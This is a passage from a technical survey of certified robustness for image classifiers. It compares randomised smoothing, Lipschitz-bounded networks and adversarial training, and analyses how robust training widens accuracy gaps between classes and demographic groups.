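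The gains on ImageNet were large. The combination of denoiser and classifier had 82.8% standard and 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and 77.1% standard and 54.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. The classifier alone had 88.6% accuracy on clean images, so smoothing lowered standard accuracy by about 6 points at the smaller radius. Much of the earlier loss evidently came from base classifiers that handled noise poorly. However, the comparison with earlier methods isn't controlled, because the new system used far larger networks and extra training data. At a radius of 3.0, it certified only 13.1% of images, fewer than several older methods, so a denoiser can't recover all the information lost to heavy noise.

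A denoised image also differs from a real photograph, which can reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained only on real photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reduces this mismatch by training the classifier on cases where the noise estimate is badly wrong. On MNIST at a radius of 1.25, this raised certified accuracy from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### From an l2 radius to an l-infinity budget

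Most results for certified training use l-infinity budgets, but an l2 radius guarantees surprisingly little under that norm. If an l-infinity attacker changes all d colour values by the full ε, the change has an l2 length of ε√d, so an l2 radius R covers the whole l-infinity box only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees l-infinity robustness only up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius guarantees only about 0.33/255. In the other direction, an l-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, because an l2 attacker may put the whole change into one value.

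On CIFAR-10, an l2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the l∞ ball of radius 8/255. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at 1.75 without extra data, well below the 35.8% that AD-CERT certifies at 8/255. The conversion lowers certified accuracy less at 2/255, where an l2 radius of 0.43 is enough. After fine-tuning their classifier on denoised images, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 with 91.2% standard accuracy, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at 2/255 with 79.2% standard accuracy. Smoothing with large pretrained networks can therefore match the best certified training at this small budget, although its guarantee is probabilistic and the comparison isn't like for like.

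A network with an l2 guarantee may resist l-infinity attacks better than its certificate implies. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tested this for BRONet, a Lipschitz-bounded network. BRONet certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an l-infinity budget of 1.95/255. Under an l-infinity attack at 2/255, it classified 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 65.8% for SABR in the same comparison. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, while IBP and SABR each reached about 35%.

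### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Lr. Suppose that this holds under l2 for a network's list of class scores F. An attacker who moves the image by δ can then move the scores by at most L‖δ‖ in total. The most damaging way to use that movement is to split it equally, lowering the winning score and raising the runner-up's, each by L‖δ‖/√2. This closes the gap between them by √2 L‖δ‖. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certified radius as

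$$R(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where y is the winning class. With L = 1 and leading scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the radius is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35, or about 90/255. The certificate requires only the scores that the network computes anyway, so prediction and proof together take a single run.

Randomised smoothing also fits this description, because the noise limits how fast the classifier can change, whatever the weights of the base network. If p is the share of votes for a label, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it takes a distance of at least 0.64 to reach zero, where the vote is even.

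Without noise, the limit must come from the weights. The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. A ReLU layer has a constant of at most 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The two-pixel network from earlier has two linear layers, which stretch vectors by at most √2 each, so the constant for its margin is 2. The margin is already a single difference between scores, so the factor of √2 drops out of the formula. The clean image has a margin of 0.3, which gives a certified radius of 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact, because the network's margin reaches zero at (0.5, 0.25), which is 0.15 away.

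The product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In an ordinary network, each layer stretches some directions much more than others. The product is correct only if an attacker can exploit the worst direction of every layer at once, so it is usually far too large, just as interval bounds are far too wide. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, or close approximations to them. They obtain these matrices by adding a penalty to the loss, using a formula that turns any parameters into a suitable matrix, or using an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

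Certifying robustness this way requires large margins as well as a known Lipschitz constant L. One common training loss is zero once the margin exceeds √2Lε and otherwise rises in proportion to the shortfall. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

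### The best Lipschitz results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a Lipschitz-bounded network that scales to two billion parameters. Its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, and the network mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some values sideways instead of using convolutions. The table gives LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results alongside those of BRONet and AOL, a design from 2022. "M" stands for million parameters, and the last three columns give certified accuracy.

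| Network | Generated training images | Standard | l2 36/255 | l2 72/255 | l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

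Among networks trained without generated images, AOL does best at a radius of 108/255, but its standard accuracy is over 13 points lower than LipNeXt's. The best network therefore depends on the radius, as does the best noise level in smoothing.

In the 2023 comparison at 36/255, COAP kept 55.3% accuracy under attack and adversarial training kept 70.2%. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2% without extra data, so it is provably more robust than that adversarially trained network, with about the same standard accuracy. The 2023 network was much smaller, though, and a larger one would probably do better after adversarial training. The result still shows that a network can have an l2 guarantee without losing the 25 points of standard accuracy that COAP lost.

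ImageNet is much harder for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet's certified accuracy is only slightly lower, at 40.7%, with 86 million parameters and generated images. At a radius of 1.0, a separately trained LipNeXt has 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. The first smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues reached 57% standard and 37% certified accuracy at that radius in 2019, using a 50-layer network and no extra images.

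### Beside l2 adversarial training

The strongest adversarially trained network in these sources comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which trained a large network partly on generated images for an l2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5). The table compares it with the best smoothed and Lipschitz-bounded classifiers for CIFAR-10. LipNeXt was tested only up to a radius of 108/255 (0.42), so the figure shown is an upper bound on its certified accuracy at 0.5.

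| Method | l2 radius | Standard | Robustness score | Kind of score | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.50 | 95.5% | 84.9% | attacked (AutoAttack) | 1, without a guarantee |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 0.50 | 91.2% | 65.5% | certified with high probability | 100,000 for a certificate |
| LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | certified | 1 |

The standard accuracies are within 5 points of each other. The robustness scores differ by much more, but adversarial training's score is measured under attack and the others are certified, so the 19-point gap between adversarial training and smoothing doesn't show how much less robust the smoothed classifier is. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing's certified accuracy is at least 9.7 points higher than LipNeXt's, so smoothing currently gives the better guarantee, although its guarantee has a small chance of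 being wrong.

Smoothing needs far more computation at prediction time than a Lipschitz-bounded network. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a data-centre GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes about two weeks. A prediction without a certificate needs much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds for a prediction on ImageNet, but it abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

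Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. Lipschitz certificates are deterministic in theory, but computer arithmetic can invalidate them. The usual method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work that found exploitable errors in the published code for one Lipschitz method. The code certified nearly all MNIST test images for a demonstration model, even though attacks within the certified radius could fool that model. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole process.

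### Which causes carry over

Cohen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of smoothing with a relaxation. They took a small residual network that other researchers had trained in 2018 with a later version of COAP, and gave smoothing's base classifier the same architecture. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest l2 radii. They attribute this to COAP regularising too heavily, which can reduce many of a network's filters to zero, whereas smoothing leaves the base classifier's weights unrestricted. This fits the explanation that bounds at unstable neurons over-regularise a network, although smoothing's probabilistic guarantee is also easier to obtain than a deterministic one.

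Discontinuous or overly complicated bounds are also specific to relaxations. A Lipschitz-bounded network has the same constant for every image, so its training loss is a simple function of its ordinary scores. Smoothing usually trains on noisy or attacked images and doesn't use its certificate as a loss. Even without unstable neurons, Lipschitz training can penalise a network on an image that no attacker could make it misclassify, because it demands a margin based on the worst possible rate of change.

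Interval and Lipschitz methods both restrict the weights to keep their bounds tight. In principle, the Lipschitz restriction needn't reduce accuracy. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score, so any boundary can have exact certificates. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some Lipschitz-bounded architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the case of several outputs is open. In practice, a network of limited size may be unable to learn large margins. Widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on a 400-class part of ImageNet raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

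A shortage of data affects Lipschitz-bounded networks, as it does adversarial training. Adding generated CIFAR-10 images to the training data of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised standard accuracy by 3 points and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by almost 12. Brau and colleagues report an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

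Smoothing itself reduces standard accuracy because noise hides details that distinguish similar images. Voting over noisy copies of an image can also shrink a class's region. If a class occupies a small area surrounded by another, most noisy copies of its images may land outside that area, and the smoothed classifier then predicts the surrounding class even if the base classifier is right about the clean image.

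The l2 results can't explain the large loss of standard accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. SortNet, which limits its rate of change by design, doesn't need a bound on unstable neurons, yet its standard accuracy at this budget is almost the same as that of the best ReLU networks from certified training. Keeping the number of unstable neurons low is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the loss. Limited capacity is a more general possible explanation, since it could affect both designs.

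## Are some classes and groups hurt more than others?

The accuracies given so far are averages over whole test sets, and an average can hide a class on which the network does much worse. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies about 16% of clean images may misclassify 6% of the cars and 35% of the cats. Researchers have measured such differences for adversarial training and randomised smoothing. For convex relaxations, the direct evidence is a claim, without figures, in the abstract of a 2022 workshop paper.

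### Classes, groups and kinds of accuracy

Class disparity is a network's accuracy on its best class minus its accuracy on its worst. Worst-class accuracy is its accuracy on the worst class alone. One measure can improve while the other gets worse. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the best class and from 40% to 20% on the worst, the disparity shrinks from 50 points to 40, even though accuracy has fallen on both classes.

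A class is a label the network can predict, such as cat or car. A demographic group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as gender or race, that the network usually doesn't predict. CIFAR-10 has no labels for people, so its disparities are only between classes.

The disparity between classes also depends on whether standard or robust accuracy is measured. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network typically misclassifies every image under a PGD attack at 8/255, so its robust accuracy is zero in every class and the disparity is zero too.

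Attacked and certified accuracy can also give different disparities. Suppose an attack leaves 65% of cars and 25% of cats correctly classified, and a verifier certifies 60% of cars and 15% of cats. The disparity is 40 points under attack and 45 points when certified. Each class's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and attacked accuracy, so the true disparity could be anything from 60 − 25 = 35 points to 65 − 15 = 50 points. If the verifier fails to certify robust images more often in one class than in another, some of the certified disparity comes from the verifier.

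### Adversarial training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. They attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. Under attack, the ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 100% in every class.

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Attacked error, adversarial training |
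|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

The class disparity in standard accuracy rises from 9.5 points after ordinary training to 28.7 after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's disparity is 48.4 points. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars. It also protects cats much less. Of the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, it still classifies about 70% of the cars correctly under attack, compared with 27% of the cats.

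The paper's figures vary slightly. It puts the average standard and attacked errors at 15.5% and 56.4%, but the classes in the table average 16.2% and 55.3%. One passage also puts the errors for cats at 32.8% and 82.4%. These differences are too small to affect the pattern.

The hardest class depends on the measure. Cats have the highest standard error and the highest attacked error, but deer lose the most accuracy between the clean test and the attacked one, 53.9 points. Dogs have the second-highest standard error, but deer and birds have higher error than dogs under attack.

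A larger network reduced the disparity between classes on clean images but hardly at all under attack. With a wide 28-layer network, Xu and colleagues measured a disparity of 21.3 points in standard accuracy and 47.9 under attack. On SVHN's house numbers, adversarial training raised the 18-layer network's disparity in standard accuracy from 3.4 points to 13.6, and the disparity under attack was 34.9 points. The network did best on the digit 1 and worst on the digit 8. Xu and colleagues also trained networks for an l2 budget of 0.5 and found similar disparities.

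Training that improves average robustness can still widen the gap between the worst class and the average. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a strong penalty had an average error under attack of 49.3%, compared with 56.4% for PGD training. The worst class's error under attack was also lower, at 77.6% compared with 82.7%, but its gap from the average grew from 26 to 28 points. The worst-class error on unattacked images rose from 33.8% to 39.1%.

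Later work reports disparities of about the same size. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* gives accuracies of 74% and 23% for the best and worst CIFAR-10 classes, a 51-point gap. These must be accuracies under attack, because the best class is usually above 90% on clean images. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) still describes adversarial training as making distinctive classes more robust while harder ones do worse. On CIFAR-100, Ahn found that stronger perturbations brought limited gains in robustness and increasingly harmed both clean accuracy and fairness.

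### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing affects classes unevenly too. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised the noise level σ on CIFAR-10, both in training and in the vote, they also recorded the accuracy of the best and worst classes on unattacked images. The average accuracies in the table are estimated from the certified radii, as before.

| Noise level σ | Average accuracy (estimate) | Worst class | Best class | Class disparity |
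|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 points |
| 0.25 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 points |
| 0.50 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 points |
| 1.00 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 points |
| 1.50 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% | 51.4 points |
| 2.00 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 points |
| 3.00 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 points |

Cats are again among the classes hurt more than others. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier correctly identified about 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1.0, it correctly identified about 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

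Disparity peaks around σ = 1.0 and then falls because accuracy on the best class keeps dropping, while accuracy on the worst class is already close to 0% and can't drop much further. Disparity is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 3.0, but worst-class accuracy drops from 42% to 1%. Worst-class accuracy is clearly the more informative measure here, since a fall in disparity could be mistaken for an improvement.

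Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed classifiers trained without noise, to separate the effect of the vote from the effect of training on noise. Before smoothing, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes. With σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 0% on at least eight classes and was 72% on the best. With σ = 0.5, it was again 0% on at least eight classes but 98% on the best, presumably because the base classifier gave nearly every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without noise to 52% at σ = 0.12 and 10% at σ = 0.25.

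Smoothing isn't normally used this way, because the standard method trains the model on noise to avoid such a collapse. But the test shows that the vote can heavily favour some classes even without noisy training.

These are all standard accuracies, so they don't show whether the guarantees are also uneven. Xu and colleagues tested this by running randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5 and plotting each class's certified errors. Cats and dogs had high errors, both with no perturbation and within a certified radius, while cars and ships had low errors, so the guarantees were uneven too. The ranking resembles the one from adversarial training, although smoothing used a different norm and no attack during training.

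### The claim about convex relaxations

*Certified defences hurt generalisation*, presented at NeurIPS workshops in 2022, is the only work here that directly claims certified training is less fair than adversarial training. The abstract reports that, in extensive experiments on realistic vision tasks, certified defences had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than empirical ones. The context makes clear that these certified defences are mainly those based on convex relaxations. The abstract doesn't name a dataset or say how large the difference is. It also doesn't define fairness, which could mean disparity between classes or between demographic groups, on any of the three kinds of accuracy.

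The 2023 paper by the same four researchers repeats the claim about accuracy and robustness, with full tables, but not the claim about fairness. De Bartolomeis and colleagues give no class-by-class results in the later paper, and mention the subject only to say, citing Mohapatra and colleagues, that randomised smoothing can make class-wise accuracy much more uneven. They don't explain why they left the fairness claim out. Its absence isn't a retraction, since they may have dropped it to keep the paper focused on average errors.

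The class disparity can be inferred from the average errors in the 2023 paper in one extreme case. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 72/255, the accuracy of the CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP networks fell to 10%. Both networks almost certainly give every image the same label, so one class has 100% accuracy and the other nine have 0%, a disparity of 100 points. Adversarial training had an average standard error of 17.2% at this budget, and its disparity was surely much smaller.

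In that case certified training is less fair by any measure of standard class accuracy, but only because the network has learned nothing. It would be odd to call this a fairness problem separate from the loss of accuracy. In any comparison between an accurate network and an inaccurate one, a difference in fairness may likewise just reflect the difference in accuracy, though this is less obvious.

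### More errors, more room for disparity

With few errors to go round, no class can have very many. If a test set has k equally large classes and the average accuracy is a, the class disparity D can't exceed

$$D \le \min\big(1,\; k\,a,\; k\,(1-a)\big)$$

where all quantities are fractions between 0 and 1. The last term is the case where every error falls on one class. The ordinarily trained network of Xu and colleagues has an average standard error of about 5.8%, so even if all its errors were on cats, the disparity would be about 58 points. With the adversarially trained network's 16%, the limit is 100 points. (The middle term does the same for very inaccurate networks, whose few correct answers could all be in one class.)

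Actual disparities are well below these limits. A more realistic baseline assumes that adversarial training multiplies every class's standard error by the same factor. The average error in the ten-class table rises by a factor of about 2.8, which would take cats from 11.3% to 31.7% and cars from 1.8% to 5.1%. The disparity would then be 26.7 points, only 2 points below the measured 28.7.

For the wide network on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 21.1 points, and the measured value is 21.3. On SVHN it gives about 9 points, but the measured value is 13.6, so adversarial training made the SVHN classes more uneven than the rise in average error would suggest.

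On CIFAR-10, cats lose many more percentage points of accuracy than cars, which matters to anyone who relies on the network to recognise cats. Relative to where they started, though, cars fare no better, since their error grew by a factor of 3.4 and that of cats by 3.1. Expecting every class's error to grow by the same factor is only one possible baseline, and it can't be right for very large errors, because no error can exceed 100%. Still, most of the increase in standard disparity on CIFAR-10 is about what one would expect from a network that makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

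Xu and colleagues ask whether the larger disparity is only a natural result of lower average accuracy. They answer with a mathematical example in which adversarial training makes the easy class more accurate and the hard class less accurate. But in their experiments with real images, every class's standard error went up.

Average accuracy doesn't fully determine disparity, however. A modified form of adversarial training from the same paper had almost the same average standard error as plain PGD training (16.0% versus 15.5%), but a much lower error on its worst class (22.5% versus 33.8%). So a network with lower average accuracy doesn't necessarily have much larger gaps between classes, and comparing methods at equal average accuracy could show real differences in disparity.

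Two of the experiments above come closest to such a comparison. Smoothing with σ = 0.12 and PGD training at 8/255 have similar average standard accuracies on CIFAR-10, about 82% and 84%. Accuracy on the worst class is 67.8% with smoothing and 65.2% with PGD training, and on the best class it is 93.4% and 93.9%. Smoothing was therefore about as uneven as adversarial training on clean images. These figures can't be used to compare disparity under attack, because the two networks resist quite different attacks and noise of 0.12 can certify only small l2 radii.

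### What a fair comparison would need

For convex relaxations and hybrid losses, a fair comparison would require class-wise results from networks with equal average accuracy. Suitable networks may already exist. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, the PGD-trained network and the SABR network had almost the same average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (35.9% and 36.1%). Splitting those figures by class would show directly whether certified training distributes the same amount of robustness less evenly.

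Standard accuracy is harder to match, because the same two networks had 78.7% and 52.7% on clean images. One option is to adversarially train for a larger perturbation budget until standard accuracy falls to the same level. De Palma and colleagues' PGD-10 network for 16/255, for example, had 58.4%. But that network would be trained for a different task, so any difference in disparity might come from the budget. A better design is to train many networks with each method, varying the budget and the weight on the bound, and plot worst-class accuracy against average accuracy. If certified training is less fair in itself, its points should lie below those of adversarial training wherever the averages overlap.

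The number of test images also limits what such a study can detect. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Even if all ten classes were equally hard, the best and worst would differ by about 5 points on average by chance alone. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with only 50 evaluation images each, so the gap from chance alone would be nearly 40 points. For such datasets, it makes more sense to compare a low percentile of class accuracy, or to identify the hardest classes on one set of images and measure them on another.

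Accuracy also varies between training runs. In the smoothing experiment, the worst class's accuracy at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a difference of a few points between two single networks would be weak evidence that one method treats that class better.

### Groups of people

Differences in accuracy between classes can create differences between demographic groups, even if the network treats everyone in a class alike. Suppose a network is right about 90% of images in an easy class and 50% in a hard one. If 80% of one group's images and 20% of another's are in the easy class, and the rest are in the hard one, the network will be right about 82% of the first group's images and 58% of the second's. Accuracy can also differ between groups within a class, and an average over classes would not reveal this.

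In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) look for a further kind of unfairness, which they call robustness bias and which can exist even if accuracy is the same for everyone. It occurs when one group's images lie closer to the decision boundary than other people's and so are easier to attack. In a small illustration, a classifier labels every point in two groups correctly, but a change of a given size can fool it on 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A different boundary also labels every point correctly but leaves 30% of each group vulnerable.

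For a group P, they compute the share of its members that the network classifies correctly and that lie further than a distance τ from the boundary:

$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in P:\; d(x) > \tau,\; \hat{y} = y\}\big|}{|P|}$$

Here d(x) is the distance from image x to the nearest boundary and ŷ is the network's answer. At τ = 0 this is essentially the group's standard accuracy, and at larger τ it is the group's robust accuracy at budget τ. Plotting it for each group shows the budgets at which their accuracies differ. The area under the curve equals the group's average distance from the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. Nanda and colleagues compare this area with the area for the rest of the data to summarize the bias over all budgets in a single number. For example, if a group's average distance is 0.4 and the rest of the data averages 0.5, the score is −0.2.

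d(x) is hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds. The upper bound comes from two attacks that search for the smallest harmful change, and the lower bound is the certified radius from randomised smoothing. These bounds are valid for each image, but a comparison of groups based on them can still be wrong if the attack or the certificate is looser for one group than for another. Smoothing also certifies the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and may itself favour some classes.

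They applied these measures to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two face photograph datasets, Adience and UTKFace. In almost all cases they found a subgroup that was less robust than the rest, sometimes one defined by race or gender. In one example, an l2 change of 0.5 to the photograph altered a network's estimate of age group for a Black woman but not for a white man. A single pair of photographs can't show how common this is, and the researchers regard predicting age from faces as a flawed task. They use the face data only to illustrate that some people may be easier for an attacker to target than others.

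The study tests whether a given classifier protects demographic groups equally, and its results give good reason to check robustness for each group. It does not compare certified with adversarial training, so it gives no basis for ranking them, and the evidence on groups is more limited than the evidence on classes.

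## Why do hard classes lose more, and what reduces the disparity?

Moving a classifier's decision boundary away from one class often brings it closer to another. Simple models of robust training predict that rare classes and classes with more varied images will do worse. Most remedies give hard classes more weight or a larger perturbation budget during training. On CIFAR-10, one method that combines the two lowered the worst class's error under attack by 13 points but raised average standard error by 1.5 points. Researchers have tested such remedies on adversarial training and randomised smoothing, but hardly at all on training with convex relaxations.

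### Two classes and one threshold

Xu and colleagues model two classes as bell curves, one more spread out than the other. They prove that the best linear classifier makes more errors on the more spread-out class, and that this gap is larger for the best robust linear classifier.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose two equally common classes are centred on −2 and 2. The easy class, at −2, has a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns every point above it to the hard class. An attacker with budget ε can push each easy point up by ε and each hard point down by ε, which has the same effect as moving the two centres closer together. The best threshold is where the two shifted curves have the same height:

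$$e^{-(t+2-\varepsilon)^2/2} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(t-2+\varepsilon)^2/8}$$

Without an attacker, the best threshold is −0.34. An attack of size 1 moves the easy class by a full standard deviation but the hard class by only half of one. Under attack, the easy curve is twice as high as the hard one at the old threshold, so raising the threshold slightly correctly classifies two more easy points for every additional hard point it misclassifies. The best threshold therefore rises to 0.24, on the hard class's side.

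The table gives the resulting errors in each class. The robust errors are exact, because the worst permitted change to each point is known.

| Training budget | Standard error, easy / hard | Robust error at budget 1, easy / hard | Average robust error at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% / 12.1% | 25.5% / 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 1.3% / 18.9% | 10.8% / 35.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% / 25.5% | 4.6% / 43.7% | 24.2% |

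Training for budget 1 lowers average robust error by 2.3 points, but only the easy class benefits. The hard class's robust error rises by 10 points.

The last row shows what a loose bound might do. If the real budget is 1 but the bound is loose enough to match an attack of size 1.5, the gap in robust error widens from 24 points to 39, and average robust error rises too. This doesn't prove that certified training widens disparity, because the looseness of a real bound varies from image to image. If the bound were loose only for the hard class, the standard errors would be 1.4% and 18.2%, slightly closer together than with an exact bound. If it were loose only for the easy class, the hard class's standard error would be 25.6%, about the same as when the bound is loose for both. The effect on real classes therefore depends on which class has the looser bounds, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues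 report averages for unstable neurons without separating the classes.

The model doesn't explain why adversarial training made even the easy CIFAR-10 classes less accurate.

### When one class is rarer

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an effect that could explain the general loss of accuracy. In its setup, both classes have the same spread, but one is more common. A robust classifier has to stop relying on features that an attacker can reverse, which usually makes it less accurate on both classes. The attack also weakens the evidence from the remaining features, so the classifier relies more on how common each class is, which lowers its accuracy on the rare class.

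In one dimension there is only one feature, so the effect of rarity appears alone. Let both classes have a standard deviation of 1, with centres at −2 and 2 as before, and let the class at −2 be R times as common. The best threshold is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{2\,(2-\varepsilon)}$$

When the common class is nine times as frequent as the rare one (R = 9), raising the perturbation budget used in training from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 0.55 to 1.10. The rare class's standard error rises from 7.3% to 18.4%, while the common class's falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the classes are equally common, ln R is zero and the threshold stays at zero for any budget.

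Hu and colleagues also give an example with 52 features, in which one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. Four of the features are strong, with averages of 1 and −1 in the two classes, and the other 48 are weak, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5. A perturbation of up to 0.75 can reverse the weak features but not the strong ones. The best ordinary classifier uses all 52 features and misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of either class. The best robust classifier uses only the four strong ones, and its standard error is 50% on the rare class but still below 0.1% on the common one. If the classes were equally common, the same formulas would give a standard error of 2.3% on both. Giving up the weak features therefore adds little error by itself, and rarity accounts for nearly all of the rare class's loss.

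The prediction about rare classes depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues found that for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common, robustness still lowers accuracy on balanced classes, but class imbalance affects the disparity differently.

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity can't explain the errors on cats. Rarity may matter more on SVHN, where the adversarially trained network does best on 1, the most common digit, and worst on 8, one of the rarest.

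### How a noisy vote shrinks a region

Randomised smoothing is biased between classes because its vote can shrink a class's decision region (the images to which the base classifier gives that label). Mohapatra and colleagues show that the effect depends on the region's shape. In d dimensions, noise of level σ typically moves an image by about σ√d, often far enough to move it out of a small region.

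For a region shaped like a ball of radius r, with c classes in total, they prove that smoothing removes the region completely once

$$\sigma > r\,\sqrt{\frac{c}{d}}$$

The number of classes, c, matters because a class can win with barely more than 1/c of the votes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 3,072 dimensions, so a decision region that is a ball of radius 5 disappears by the time the noise level σ reaches 0.29, which is within the usual range.

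A region that extends forever in some directions can shrink but doesn't disappear. If it is shaped like a cone, its tip recedes in proportion to σ. On CIFAR-10, strong enough noise shrinks any such region that fits inside a cone whose sides are less than about 83 degrees from its axis. At 90 degrees, the cone would fill half the space, so this condition excludes only very wide regions.

Training the base classifier on noisy images partly offsets the shrinking. A compact class has more images near its boundary, so noise during training expands its region more than those of other classes. Too much noise can expand the regions of a few compact classes until they dominate the rest. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the noise used in training should depend on the geometry of the data.

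Smoothing tends to hurt classes with small or narrow regions, whereas the two-curve model predicts that adversarial training hurts classes with varied images. A class can have both properties. Cat photographs may vary a lot and still occupy a narrow region between dogs and other animals, which would explain why cats do badly under both methods. This is a guess, because the proofs concern idealised shapes and neither group measured the region for cats.

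### Images that every certified network fails on

Mao and colleagues found the same overlap in failures on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.3, all six MNIST networks failed certification on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images. Each network failed on an average of about 620 images, so nearly three-quarters of a typical network's failures were common to all six. At a budget of 0.1, all six failed on 93 images, and each network failed on an average of about 160.

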